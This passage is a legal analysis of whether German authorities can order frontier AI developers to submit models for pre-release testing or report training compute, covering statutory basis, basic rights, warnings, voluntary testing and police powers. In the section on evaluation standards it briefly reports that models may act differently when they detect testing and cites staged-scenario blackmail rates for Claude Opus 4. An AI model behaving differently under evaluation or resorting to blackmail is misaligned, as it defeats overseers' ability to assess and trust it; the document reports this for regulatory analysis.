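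The same reasoning applied to residual risk, the risk that remains after all the required precautions. Marburger's *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) defines a technical risk as possible but uncertain damage from making or using technical systems. Its size depends on the likelihood and probable extent of the damage. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it had to be. But the authority could grant a licence without absolute certainty that no damage would occur.

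The German Federal Constitutional Court (1978) explained in its headnotes that demanding certainty that a technology is harmless would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. The court said that an assessment based on "practical reason" had to be enough, and that citizens must bear the uncertainty beyond that threshold as a socially adequate burden.

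Parliament must act before a regulator can rely on Kalkar to argue that the executive should handle fast-moving technology. In Kalkar, Section 7 already required a licence, stated who needed one and gave the conditions. The argument before the Court was about how open those conditions could be. No German statute contains an equivalent decision about releasing AI models.

In its climate decision, the German Federal Constitutional Court agreed that detailed legislation can sometimes weaken basic rights in a field that keeps changing. But it rejected dynamic protection as an argument against requiring a statute for the emission amounts, because Germany first needed a framework that would make further progress possible, rather than a way to keep existing rules up to date with new knowledge. That reasoning concerned the long planning periods of climate policy and does not transfer automatically,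 but a regulator who wants to introduce compulsory model tests from scratch is in much the same position.

Kalkar also differs in what the plaintiff wanted. He was a neighbour seeking more protection, and the open standard gave him that, at least in principle. An AI developer challenging a testing order would complain of too much regulation. A standard that keeps rising is a burden the developer cannot fully plan for, so "dynamic protection" would be an argument for the public's side of the case.

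### What counts as essential?

The obvious complaint about the doctrine is that nobody can say in advance what is essential. German lawyers joke that "essential" means whatever the Constitutional Court considers essential. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concluded that no clear criteria exist for deciding what parliament may delegate. The results can also look arbitrary. Judges treated the choice of a compulsory foreign language at school as essential but not the spelling reform, although both affect what many children learn.

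A ministry drafting an AI bill cannot be sure how much detail the act needs to survive a legal challenge. It may include more than necessary as a precaution, and parliament then has to amend the act whenever the technology changes. If the ministry includes too little, a developer may get the whole scheme struck down years later.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that it works as a sliding scale, so it need not have a sharp line. The proportionality test has no sharp line either, and courts use it routinely. Courts have also built up groups of cases in particular fields, such as schools, which make new cases in those fields easier to predict. Article 80 also gives courts a text to apply. These replies are reasonable for schools but weaker for AI, where there are no comparable cases yet.

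Critics and defenders of the doctrine disagree mainly about how much a statute must contain, so the objection matters less when a regulator acts without any statute. A developer can win against such an order without relying on the doctrine. The uncertainty affects a regulator who relies on a broad old provision and a parliament that wants to write a new one.

### What a statute for the two orders would have to contain

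No German court has ruled on a statute of this kind. Judging by the school, Kalkar and climate decisions, the work would probably have to be divided roughly like this:

| Who decides | Testing order | Reporting order |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament: who is covered | Developers of models above a stated level of compute or capability | Developers whose training exceeds a stated amount of compute |
| Parliament: trigger | The planned release of a new model, with a rule for modified versions | A training run passing the threshold |
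| Parliament: duty | Access for stated kinds of tests and a maximum waiting period | The dates and compute of the run, within a fixed deadline |
| Parliament: consequences | What the authority may do after an alarming result | What the authority may use the reports for |
| Parliament: secrets | Who may handle the model and the findings, and for how long | Who may see the figures |
| Ministry, by ordinance | Test methods, technical form of access, updated thresholds within limits | Rules for counting operations, updated thresholds within limits |
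| Authority | Which of the permitted tests a particular model needs | Whether to extend a deadline in a particular case |

The burden on developers can depend heavily on what triggers the 30-day period. Developers often release several versions of a model and then keep updating them. If every update started a new period, a company that updated its model once a month would never be free to release anything. Parliament would therefore have to settle, at least in outline, how much a model must change before it counts as new.

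The reporting order raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model on text and another 2 × 10^24 to teach it to carry out tasks. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but neither stage reaches it alone. Parliament should decide whether all training that goes into a model counts. A ministry could then specify by ordinance how to count repeated or abandoned runs.

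A ministry could also update the threshold as training methods improve. But lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would make it a hundred times stricter and could bring in many companies that parliament never thought about. The statute could prevent this by allowing changes only between, say, 10^24 and 10^27, and only to keep the duty focused on the most capable models. A purpose without a numerical range might be enough for the reporting order. For the testing order, the range would be a sensible precaution. (The AI Act has its own compute threshold, and whether EU law leaves room for a German one is a separate question.)

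The most important choice is what happens after a model fails a test. A statute could let the developer release the model after 30 days whatever the evaluators found, as the sample order does. If parliament wanted the authority to be able to block the release, the statute would have to say so and state what kind of danger justified it, because a ban is more severe than a 30-day delay, roughly as expelling a pupil is more severe than making them repeat a year.

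Protecting secrets is also essential, because a leak may do permanent damage. A copied model can spread beyond anyone's control, and evaluators may discover ways to attack other companies' software. Parliament would have to decide whether the authority may take a copy of the model or must test it on the developer's own servers, and whether it may pass its findings to the police or the intelligence services. An ordinance could set the technical security measures. Training figures are less sensitive, but competitors could still infer from them that a large new model is coming, so even a short reporting statute would need a confidentiality rule.

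### Is "the state of the art in model evaluation" definite enough?

A drafter might borrow from the older laws and require tests "in accordance with the state of the art in model evaluation". Kalkar supports this, because the Court accepted an even more open standard for a reactor type with which Germany had little experience, and held that how precise a statute must be depends on the nature of its subject. Model evaluation changes so quickly that a statutory list of tests could be out of date before it took effect.

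However, a reference to the state of the art works only if there is an established body of knowledge to refer to. Nuclear engineers disagreed about many things in 1978, but they could draw on established physics and decades of work with other reactors. Model evaluators have much less to draw on, and no agreed way to show that a model would not behave dangerously in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The German government was still calling for reliable test methods in October 2026. If each side's experts described entirely different practices, a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

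The phrase would probably be definite enough for the sample testing order, particularly if an ordinance listed the current methods and gave developers notice of changes. This is because the phrase would mainly govern how the authority carries out its evaluation. Immature methods make the results less useful, but the developer could still foresee its own duties. It would know from the rest of the statute that it had to provide access, which dangers the authority could test for and that the wait would end after 30 days.

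A requirement to *pass* a state-of-the-art evaluation before releasing the model would be much more doubtful. Such a standard covers how to measure a behavior but sets no limit on it. Even with a flawless test method, a judge could not determine from the standard whether a model should be kept off the market for blackmail in 84 percent of staged scenarios, the AfD deputies' figure for Claude Opus 4, or in 8 percent. The Atomic Energy Act at least set a goal, the necessary precaution against damage, and linked it to the protection of life, health and property.

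An AI statute would need something comparable. Parliament could prohibit the release of a model that substantially increases the ability of people without specialist training to make a dangerous pathogen. "Substantially" is vague, but evaluators could assess whether a model meets that standard, and judges could review the assessment. An independent expert committee could apply the standard to individual models, since German courts already allow such bodies some discretion in evaluative decisions.

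Parliament would also have to monitor whether the tests worked. Under the Kalkar decision, it may have to reconsider a law if later developments undermine the basis on which it acted. If, after a few years, the official evaluations proved unable to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, parliament would struggle to justify a 30-day delay to carry them out.

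## Which safety demands count as a burden

A regulator without a statute may still act in ways that burden nobody, so it might try to publish a warning, agree on tests with developers, or attach safety conditions to public money. It needs a statute for these measures only if they amount to an interference (Eingriff), meaning state action that restricts a right.

*Rethinking the Doctrinal System of Fundamental Rights* (Albers 2002) describes the classic, narrow definition of interference with a basic right. Under this definition, the state interferes only when it addresses to the holder of the right an order or prohibition that is made by or under a law, is backed by sanctions, and reduces the freedom the right protects. A ban on selling a certain wine therefore interferes with a wine merchant's rights, but a ministry's announcement that the wine contains antifreeze does not, even if it ruins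 him, because nobody has ordered him to do anything.

Courts have since given up one element after another, and Albers concludes that none of them still seems really necessary. If police officers stand outside a shop and turn its customers away, they have given the shopkeeper no order, but the business is affected as if they had closed it. Under the wider modern definition, such factual or indirect effects can also be an interference.

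The wider definition covers too much, because almost everything the state does leaves somebody worse off. A new bypass takes customers from a petrol station, and a minister's speech can move a share price. If every such disadvantage counted, parliament would have to authorise practically all government activity in advance. Courts therefore have to draw a line between cases like the police officers and cases like the bypass, and the Basic Law does not define interference.

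### Why both sample orders are interferences

Both sample orders clearly count as burdens on occupational freedom. Article 12 of the Basic Law protects this freedom, which covers any lasting activity that serves to earn a living, including the business of a company run for profit. Both orders are commands to the developer, backed by penalty payments, so they meet even the classic definition of a burden.

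The two orders differ in severity, though neither is among the most serious restrictions on occupational freedom under Article 12. Since its pharmacy judgment of 1958, the Federal Constitutional Court has distinguished between rules on how people practise an occupation and limits on who may enter it, which need much stronger reasons. Both orders only regulate practice, because a developer under either one remains free to build and sell AI models. This helps the authority when a court examines proportionality, but it does not remove the need for a statute.

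The developer could also try to rely on the right to property in Article 14. Article 14 would not entitle it to compensation for a month of lost sales, because the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 26 June 2002* (2002) treats expected earnings as an opportunity, not as property. But the Court counted the legal freedom to offer one's goods for sale as part of what an owner already holds. The testing order suspends that freedom, so Article 14 may apply alongside Article 12. The reporting order does not affect that freedom.

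Both orders also require the developer to reveal information it may want to keep secret. In 2006 the Constitutional Court held that Article 12 protects trade and business secrets, which are facts about a company that only a limited group of people know and that the company has a legitimate interest in keeping from others. The case concerned cost documents that Deutsche Telekom had given to the telecommunications regulator. Competitors were suing over charges the regulator had approved, and Telekom successfully challenged the Federal Administrative Court's decision to allow the documents into the proceedings. If competitors learn such secrets, the company can no longer profit from being the only one to know them. Article 12 applies both when the state publishes such facts and when it demands them.

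A model's parameters and training methods are clearly secrets in this sense, unless the developer has published them. The figures in the reporting order are less obviously sensitive, but a competitor can learn a good deal from them. In the earlier example, a 29-day run on ten thousand chips uses roughly seven million chip-hours, so at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the developer spent about 14 million dollars. A competitor who also knows the dates can guess when the next model will appear.

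An authority's promise to keep everything confidential would make the interference milder and easier to justify, but the developer would still have to hand over the secret, so the authority would still need a statute. Even if the developer had already published its figures and had no secret left to protect, the reporting order would still be an enforceable command, and a court would look for its legal basis.

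### American, Irish and German developers

Most frontier developers are not German, so they may not be able to rely on these rights. Article 12 grants its rights to "all Germans", and Article 19(3) extends the basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows. In 1948 and 1949, the drafters of the Basic Law saw no reason to give foreign companies the same protection, and von Mangoldt, who chaired the responsible committee, proposed adding the word "domestic" to make this clear.

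European integration has since changed part of this. The Constitutional Court's *Beschl. vom 19.07.2011* (2011) concerned an Italian maker of Le Corbusier furniture that had sued over replicas in a German exhibition hall and lost in Germany's highest civil court. The Constitutional Court allowed the company to rely on the right to property. The judges admitted that reading "domestic" as "German or European" would stretch the text too far, but they extended the right anyway because EU law forbids discrimination by nationality and takes priority over the restriction in Article 19(3).

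The extension requires a sufficient link to Germany, which the BVerfG said a company will normally have if it does business in the country and can sue and be sued in its courts. The furniture maker still lost, because the court found no violation of its property right. Lawyers disagree about whether an EU company can invoke Article 12 itself, given the words "all Germans", or receives equivalent protection through the general freedom of action in Article 2(1), but the practical result is much the same.

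Companies from outside the EU have no such exception. In March 2017, prosecutors investigating the Volkswagen diesel scandal searched the Munich office of Jones Day, an American law firm that Volkswagen had hired, and seized documents and data. The firm complained that the search violated its basic rights. The BVerfG's *Beschluss vom 27. Juni 2018* (2018) rejected the complaint as inadmissible. Foreign companies can invoke only the Basic Law's procedural guarantees, such as the right to a hearing, which must protect everyone who takes part in a case.

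A company's seat determines whether it is domestic. A company with several locations has its seat where its top management takes most of its decisions. Jones Day had more than 40 offices, three of them in Germany, but did not claim to be run from any of the German ones. The BVerfG's *Beschl. vom 08.11.2022* (2022) confirmed that the nationality of a company's owners does not matter. A Munich developer wholly owned by Americans is therefore domestic if its managers actually run it from Munich.

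An American AI developer would have little chance of relying on its German branch instead if that branch were a sales office that took its instructions from California. In 2009 the court treated an English law partnership like a domestic one because the German offices that prosecutors had searched were organisationally independent. Jones Day could not show such independence. Its local heads worked under the supervision of the firm's managing partner, and it had not explained whether the Munich office controlled its own budget or staff. The judges left open whether a company from outside the EU could use this exception at all.

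An Irish subsidiary is in a better position if managers in Dublin run the European business, because it then has its seat in the EU and can invoke the basic rights in Germany. If those managers only sign contracts negotiated in California, the seat test points to California. Even then, the subsidiary can argue that it has these rights, because the BVerfG applied the test subject to the EU's freedom of establishment, which protects companies validly founded in a member state.

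| Where the developer is run | Substantive basic rights | Suit in the administrative courts | Constitutional complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | Yes | Only over procedural guarantees |
| Dublin | Yes, with a sufficient link to Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Munich | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A German authority might argue that it can order an American developer to submit its model because the company has no basic rights to interfere with. This technical argument is stronger than it sounds, because an administrative court annuls an order only if it is unlawful and also violates a right of the plaintiff. An American company cannot invoke the general freedom of action that a German company can always rely on.

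The American company should win nevertheless. Article 20(3) binds officials to the law and makes no exception for dealings with foreigners. A 1954 friendship and trade treaty between Germany and the United States also helps. The BVerfG rejected Jones Day's argument that this treaty gave it basic rights, because the treaty ranks as an ordinary federal statute and cannot amend the constitution. But the judges read it as giving American companies equal access to the ordinary courts. That access would be worth very little if the courts told every American plaintiff that it had no right to enforce. The authority would also have to argue in open court that its officials may give foreign companies whatever orders they like, and it is hard to imagine German judges accepting that.

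The American developer is therefore worse off mainly at the last stage. If it lost in the Federal Administrative Court, it could not ask the Constitutional Court to review the order under Article 12. An authority might address its orders to the American parent to avoid that review, but the Irish subsidiary could bring its own case if it is the company that offers the model to German customers, because the 30-day wait stops its business as well.

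### When a warning works like a ban

Among the softer measures, official warnings have produced the most case law. In 1985 the authorities discovered that some wines on sale in Germany contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The public was alarmed, and the wine market largely collapsed. The federal health ministry published a list of the contaminated wines and their bottlers. Two bottlers complained that they could no longer sell even their uncontaminated wine.

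The bottlers lost in every court. In the glycol decision of 2002, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Article 12 gives a company the right to take part in a market but not to succeed in it. A market depends on information, so a company that sells there has to put up with criticism of its products, which it can answer with its own advertising. Correct and objective information from the state is therefore not an interference, even if it drives customers away.

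No statute had authorised the list. The judges held that directing the country is the federal government's task, and that when the government can perform a task by informing the public, the task normally includes the power to do that. However, a task never includes the power to issue orders.

The judges required that the matter fall within the government's responsibility and that the information be correct and soberly worded. If the facts are still uncertain, the government has to investigate them as carefully as it can, hear the companies concerned where appropriate, and tell the public what remains unclear. The government did this fairly well with the wine list, warning readers that the results applied only to the wines examined and that the same bottler might also have sold clean wine under the same name.

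On the same day, the Court decided a second case about official statements. Ministers had called the Osho meditation movement a "sect", a "psycho sect", "destructive" and "pseudo-religious", and had accused it of manipulating its members. According to Albers, the judges accepted "sect" and "psycho sect" but found that the other labels and the accusation impaired the movement's religious freedom. They still did not require a statute. They reasoned that official statements vary so much, and their effects are so hard to predict, that parliament could only have written a vague general clause, which would have added nothing. The harsher labels were unlawful because the government had given no facts to justify them.

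Albers generally agrees that a religious movement is not protected from every critical statement by the government. For companies, she thinks the Court failed to define what protection Article 12 gives them against official information. The Court took its idea of how a market works from ordinary competition law and then used it to decide what the constitution protects. It also described the government's task so broadly that hardly anything falls outside it. Her most serious objection is that in the Osho case, the judges found an impairment of a basic right and then excused the government from needing a statute. She warns against applying this reasoning beyond public statements, because a statutory basis is one of the main guarantees of basic rights. The warning matters for AI because a ministry could otherwise argue that any measure too novel or varied for parliament to regulate needs no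 statute either.

Under the glycol decision, a government statement counts as an interference if, in its aim and effect, it replaces a measure that would have been an interference. So the government can't avoid the rules on bans by issuing a press release instead.

In the test case, the health minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, Barbara Steffens, asserted in a press release and a decree in 2011 that e-cigarettes were medicines, as the law firm Redeker (2014) reported. Selling them without approval would then have been an offence. The ministry had not banned any products, but the risk of prosecution would probably make shopkeepers stop selling them just as quickly as a ban. In November 2014 the Federal Administrative Court treated the minister's statements as equivalent to a ban, so they needed a statutory basis.

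The ministry did not have one. According to the National Law Review's *German Supreme Administrative Court Confirms E-Cigarettes Are Not Medicines*, the judges found that manufacturers did not market the liquids as a treatment for any disease, so the liquids did not qualify as medicines by presentation. The medicines act therefore did not apply. Without it, the authorities also had no power to issue official warnings, as parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, noted in a paper on sales bans.

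The e-cigarette statements differ from the wine list mostly in their content. The list gave laboratory results and left consumers to decide what to drink, whereas in the e-cigarette statements the ministries incorrectly told traders that the law prohibited their business.

Applied to AI, this leaves the federal government considerable room. Suppose the digital ministry publishes the results of tests on a released model, which completed 20 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. Some businesses cancel their subscriptions. If the result is correct, and the ministry explains that a simulation does not show how the model behaves against a defended network, this is market information of the kind the Court allowed. The immaturity of model evaluation makes such caveats more important than they were for wine, where a laboratory could measure the glycol. If the ministry called the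 model "a weapon for terrorists" on the same evidence, it would breach the duty to be objective. (The BSI has its own statutory power to warn, with its own conditions.)

A list of developers that have refused official testing would be harder to judge. It would be accurate, and customers might well want to know. A neutral table that named every developer and stated which models official evaluators had examined would probably be lawful. But if the ministry wrote to one developer that it would appear in a prominent warning until it held back its next model for 30 days, the warning would have the same effect as the testing order and would need the same statutory basis. Similarly, if the BNetzA announced that releasing an untested model was illegal when no law said so, it would repeat the mistake a ministry made in the e-cigarette case.

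### Voluntary testing and the DE-AISI

The German government has chosen cooperation for now. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up the DE-AISI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Germany had committed to supporting such institutes. Pralle and colleagues describe the DE-AISI as a virtual institution for the time being, with a "nucleus" of existing staff and resources. The BSI covers security and the BNetzA covers safety. The nucleus was reportedly working by early August, before the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. In a second phase the government wants to give the institute more capacity and a broader range of subjects, but it has not yet settled the institute's permanent legal form.

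The institute is supposed to test frontier models and advise the government, not to supervise anyone. It needs no power to interfere because a developer that submits its model voluntarily suffers no interference. The testing order and a voluntary 30-day evaluation could involve the same model, tests and evaluators, but they differ legally because the developer can refuse only the voluntary evaluation.

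Bitkom wants to keep it this way and asks for an institute explicitly without a regulatory mandate. Its model is the UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 and now employs more than 250 people. Bitkom says the large developers voluntarily give that institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. Its evaluators can find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed, and the company can fix them before release. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* mentions extensive pre-release tests of Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

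The argument is partly about trust, since an engineer who expects a fine for every weakness she reveals will reveal as few as possible. According to Pralle and colleagues, other interest groups have made the same point and want the DE-AISI to be clearly separate from the BSI and the BNetzA. The present structure does not fit this demand well, because the institute's nucleus draws on both authorities. A developer that lets BNetzA staff examine its model may reasonably wonder whether their colleagues in market surveillance will learn the results. A written agreement could restrict who sees the findings, but separating the institute from the two authorities would be simpler.

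Bitkom proposes setting up the institute as a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, with at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wants the money released in stages as the institute hires leading experts. A GmbH could hire faster and pay more than an ordinary authority. This legal form would also fairly reliably keep the institute from becoming a regulator, because a private-law company can issue binding orders only if a statute gives it that power. Bitkom does call for a statute, but to exempt the institute from a rule that limits salaries at publicly funded bodies and, later, to give it access to classified information.

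The developers with the most to hide can stay away. A company can also submit one model and keep back another, or give the evaluators too little time to find anything. The British experience shows that some leading companies will cooperate with a very good institute, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would behave if it were in financial trouble or considered safety testing a waste of time. A German institute also has to offer developers something they do not already get from the British one, or they may see no point in repeating the procedure.

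A regulatory mandate wouldn't solve all of these problems. An unwilling developer can comply with the exact terms of an order and still make an evaluation nearly useless, for example by providing access without explaining how the model works. Voluntary testing probably produces better information about cooperative developers, and compulsory testing probably produces at least some about the others.

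### Agreements under pressure

A regulator's request can be hard to distinguish from an order, but not all pressure is unlawful. An official might warn a developer that the government will ask parliament for a testing law if companies like it refuse. The developer then faces nothing worse than the normal democratic process, and it can still refuse and argue against the law in public.

Suppose a frontier AI developer has applied for permits to build a data centre near Frankfurt, and an official mentions that the application would move faster if the developer submitted its new model for evaluation. The developer is entitled to a proper decision on the data centre whether or not it submits the model, so the official is offering something it already has a right to. If the developer agrees, it does so to avoid a disadvantage that the authority could not lawfully impose. Treating this agreement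 as voluntary would let the authority use hints to secure an evaluation that it has no power to order.

In cases between these examples, courts would have to look at the developer's actual alternatives. The most useful questions seem to be whether the developer could refuse without losing anything it was entitled to, whether the threatened consequence was related to the model's safety, and whether the authority could lawfully have carried out its threat. A threat to use an existing power for its proper purpose is normally acceptable, because the developer would have to accept that measure anyway, but a threat to send inspectors from an unrelated department every week is not.

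If the parties put their agreement into a contract under public law, the Administrative Procedure Act requires that what the company promises serve the authority's public tasks, be reasonable in the circumstances, and have a factual connection with what the authority promises in return. Lawyers call the requirement of a factual connection the ban on tying (Koppelungsverbot). A contract that exchanged a model evaluation for a building permit would violate the ban and be void. If the authority instead offered to share its findings from the evaluation and keep them confidential, the connection would be obvious.

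A valid contract can be quite strict. The developer could promise not to release a model for 30 days after handing it over, and the authority could sue if the developer broke that promise. The authority could impose penalty payments on its own, as it could under the testing order, only if the developer had agreed in the contract to immediate enforcement. Many voluntary commitments by AI companies are much looser, and a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

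A regulator's hint about a developer's data centre is improper whatever the developer's size. A large American developer with expensive lawyers can resist such a hint more easily than a start-up with 20 employees, so size will mostly affect who complains. A start-up that depends on the regulator's goodwill may submit its model and say nothing, in which case no court will decide whether it consented freely.

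### Conditions on public money

The state can also influence developers by funding them. German authorities hand out many subsidies without a specific statute, because a subsidy doesn't interfere with the recipient's rights and can be turned down. Parliament has usually approved the sum in the budget, and courts generally accept this as enough. The budget act permits the government to spend the money but creates no rights or duties for anyone outside the state. A budget item for AI research could therefore pay for model tests, but it could not oblige a developer to undergo one.

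Albers notes that benefits, too, can need a legal basis under special conditions. The standard example is newspaper subsidies, since a government that chooses which papers to pay could influence what they print. A subsidy that deliberately damages the recipient's competitors may also need a statute.

A condition attached to a subsidy raises a different problem, as a case in Munich shows. The city subsidised electric bicycles for environmental reasons. *Germany and Cults*, published by the magazine Bitter Winter and harshly critical of such conditions, recounts that a musician who belonged to Scientology applied for a grant in August 2018. The application form required her to declare that she would not apply, teach or spread the ideas of Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard.

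The Bavarian appeal court (VGH München) treated the exclusion as an interference with freedom of belief in its *Urteil v. 16.06.2021* (2021), even if nobody has a right to a subsidised bicycle. The city wanted to prevent an organisation it considered hostile to the constitution from improving its image through the scheme, but the judges held that this did not justify excluding the organisation's members. The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) agreed the following year. According to its *Kein Förderausschluss wegen fehlender Scientology-Distanzierung* (2022), demanding a declaration of belief from applicants for an environmental grant fell outside a municipality's responsibilities because it was not a local matter, and it also violated freedom of belief and the right to equal treatment.

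Munich also required a similar declaration from parents' groups that ran their own childcare and applied for voluntary city grants. In *Urteil v. 28.12.2022* (2022), the Munich administrative court (VG München) again found an interference with freedom of belief, and this time the judgment's headings expressly mention the missing statutory authorisation. The city needed no special statute to award the grants, but it did need one to impose the condition.

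Under these cases, not every condition is an interference. Munich asked people about their beliefs, which the constitution protects especially strongly and which had nothing to do with bicycles. Safety conditions on AI funding would mostly concern how a company does business, and they can be closely connected to what the state is paying for.

Germany's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Jülich, has about 24,000 AI chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a training run of 10^25 operations would take the whole machine roughly 12 days. If the state granted a developer that much time on an expensive public facility, it could surely ask for the dates and size of the run, most of which it would already know from operating the computer. It could probably also require a 30-day evaluation before the developer released the model, because the public has an interest in not paying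 for a dangerous one.

The case is weaker if the condition covers all of the developer's models, including those it trained elsewhere with its own money. The state would then be using 12 days of computer time to regulate the entire company. A condition that the developer must not criticise the government's AI policy would fail for much the same reasons as Munich's declaration. How much the applicant needs the support should also matter. A university spin-off may have no other way to train a large model, while a leading American developer can use its own data centre.

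Safety conditions on public computing grants have limited reach in practice, because the companies that need public computers are rarely the ones with the most capable models. If a developer takes a grant and then breaks the condition, the authority can normally revoke the grant and demand repayment, but it cannot stop the model's release on the basis of the grant alone.

Procurement works similarly, except that the state is a customer. Nobody has to sell to the government, so a contract clause does not normally interfere with anyone's rights. For example, the planned €250 million framework contract for secure AI platforms could require suppliers to offer only models that have undergone an independent evaluation. Procurement law requires such conditions to be connected to the subject of the contract and to treat bidders equally. A test of the model that federal employees will use clearly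 has that connection, but a duty to report every training run anywhere in the company is much harder to connect to an office assistant for civil servants.

A large buyer can change a whole market if suppliers decide that maintaining separate products is not worth the trouble. A developer that prepares its model for official tests to win a federal contract may offer the tested version to everyone. But the federal government is one customer among many for a company that sells worldwide. A developer that finds the conditions too demanding can decline the contract and still release its model to the German public immediately.

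## General powers to avert danger

Every German state has a general clause (Generalklausel), a statutory provision that lets its police or public-order authorities act against dangers that no other statute mentions. This clause supports the best argument that regulators need no new law. It grants a power, which the BSI's task provision does not, and its wording is broad enough to cover new technologies. It doesn't limit authorities to particular measures, so they could in principle use it to demand access to a model or to stop a release. The worse the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before an authority may step in, so a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people looks like an obvious case for the clause.

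This argument is good when someone has already shown that a model is dangerous, but much weaker when nobody outside the company has examined the model, which is the situation the testing order is meant for.

### The wording of the clause

The police act of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state in which the BNetzA and the BSI have their seats, is a typical example. Section 8, as reprinted in the textbook chapter *Die Generalklausel als Befugnistyp des Polizeirechts*, lets the police take "the necessary measures" to avert a "concrete danger" to public safety that exists "in the individual case". The public-order authorities have a similar clause in section 14 of their own act. The elements are:

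- *The authority.* Only the state's police or public-order authorities may use these clauses. The BNetzA and the BSI are federal authorities, so having an office in Bonn does not help them.
- *"May".* As in other statutes, the word gives the authority a choice.
- *Necessary measures.* The clause leaves the type of measure open, within the limits of proportionality.
- *Public safety.* Ibler (2013), in *Gefahrenverdacht und polizeiliche Generalklausel*, lists what this covers: the rights of individuals, the legal order and the functioning of state institutions. Life, health and computer systems are all included.
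- *Concrete danger.* Most of the difficulty with AI lies here.
- *No special rule.* The clause applies only where the act's more specific provisions, such as those on searching a home, do not.

The police may normally act only against a "disturber" (Störer), a person responsible for the danger. They may act against bystanders only in an emergency.

A federal regulator would therefore need a state authority to issue any order under a general clause. The BSI could supply an expert opinion, but the state authority would have to make the decision and defend it in court.

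### The view from the Kreuzberg

The clause goes back to the Prussian code of 1794, which made it the "office" of the police to maintain public peace, security and order and to avert danger. Officials soon read "public order" as general public welfare, which let them intervene in almost every part of life. The authorities had also intervened broadly in earlier centuries, when, as Durner recounts in *Kreuzbergerkenntnis*, they chained bakers to the pillory for making their rolls too small.

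In 1879 the Berlin police issued an ordinance to protect a national monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. The ordinance limited the height of new buildings nearby to preserve views of the monument and the view over Berlin from its foot. The police then refused a landowner permission for a four-storey apartment building, and he sued.

The Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled for him on 14 June 1882. The judges held that the police had no statutory basis for the ordinance, because "public order" did not mean the whole common good. The drafters of the code had considered adding "public prosperity" and decided against it. The judges accepted that a grossly ugly building might disturb public order, but a slightly worse view did not. Protecting views therefore required a special law. Durner credits this requirement with eventually producing separate fields of law for town planning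 and historic monuments.

Under the Kreuzberg judgment, a government's wish to keep an overview of the AI industry, strengthen public trust in AI or make developers more professional cannot support an order under the general clause. These aims may be good for the country, but none of them averts a danger. This is a problem for the reporting order, because its most natural purpose is to keep the state informed.

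### Danger, suspicion and precaution

A danger is a situation that will probably damage a protected interest in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. *Gefahrenabwehr und Gefahrenvorsorge* (Hartmann 2012) divides the assessment into a diagnosis, in which the authority establishes the facts and what usually follows from them, and a prognosis, in which it predicts what will happen in this case. The authority does not need to understand the mechanism. If experience or statistics show that a certain type of boiler explodes, the police can act before engineers know why.

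German law distinguishes four situations:

| Term | Meaning | AI example | Use of the general clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete danger | Harm is sufficiently probable in an individual case | A developer is about to publish a model that reliably breaks into a control system used by German waterworks | Orders to individuals |
| Abstract danger | A type of conduct typically leads to such cases | Records show that unsupervised AI agents of a certain kind regularly break into other people's computers | General rules, in the form of a police ordinance |
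| Suspected danger | Facts point to a danger, but the authority knows that important information is missing | A leaked summary suggests that a new model gave working instructions for growing a pathogen | Disputed; at most, mainly temporary measures |
| Precaution | Harm is conceivable, but knowledge is too thin for a prediction | A large model might have harmful abilities that nobody has thought of testing | None |

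Harm can be "sufficiently probable" without being more likely than not. Courts use a sliding scale in which the required probability falls as the value of the threatened interest and the possible damage rise. If lives are at stake, a fairly remote possibility may be enough. The risk of a mere nuisance is never enough, however likely it is.

Judges assess the prediction of danger by what the police could have known when they made the decision. Suppose the police stop a release because a careful test indicates that the model can shut down a power station, and engineers later discover that the test equipment was faulty. The order was still lawful if the police had investigated properly and could not have known about the fault. An order based only on an official's panic over a newspaper article would have been unlawful.

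A developer could object that a model harms nobody until a criminal uses it. Lawyers used to call this kind of problem "latent danger". The teaching notes of the FernUniversität in Hagen give the example of a rural pig farm whose smell becomes a danger only when houses are built next to it. Ibler does not consider a latent danger sufficient for the general clause. The comparison seems right for a model that a company keeps on its own servers for a few trusted employees, but it is much less convincing for a model released to millions of people, because somebody will almost certainly try to misuse it.

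Bavaria has an additional category, "impending danger" (drohende Gefahr), which allows its police to act somewhat earlier. Heißenhuber (2025) mentions a recent Bavarian Constitutional Court judgment on this category in *Abgrenzungen der Gefahrbegriffe*. Police might therefore be able to issue an order against a developer in Munich slightly sooner than against one in Cologne, but the Bavarian police still need facts about the particular case.

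### Could an evaluation be a way to investigate?

A regulator without proof of a danger might describe the evaluation as an investigation of a suspected one. German lawyers call this a Gefahrerforschungseingriff, a measure that interferes with someone's rights in order to find out whether a danger exists. A standard example is drilling into land to check for contamination.

According to Ibler, most German lawyers accept the general clause as a basis for these measures and for temporary safeguards such as closing off a street. They disagree about whether the police can only require the owner to tolerate an investigation or can also demand active help. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer that only has to tolerate an evaluation must let the evaluators use the model but need not build them a special interface or explain its training methods.

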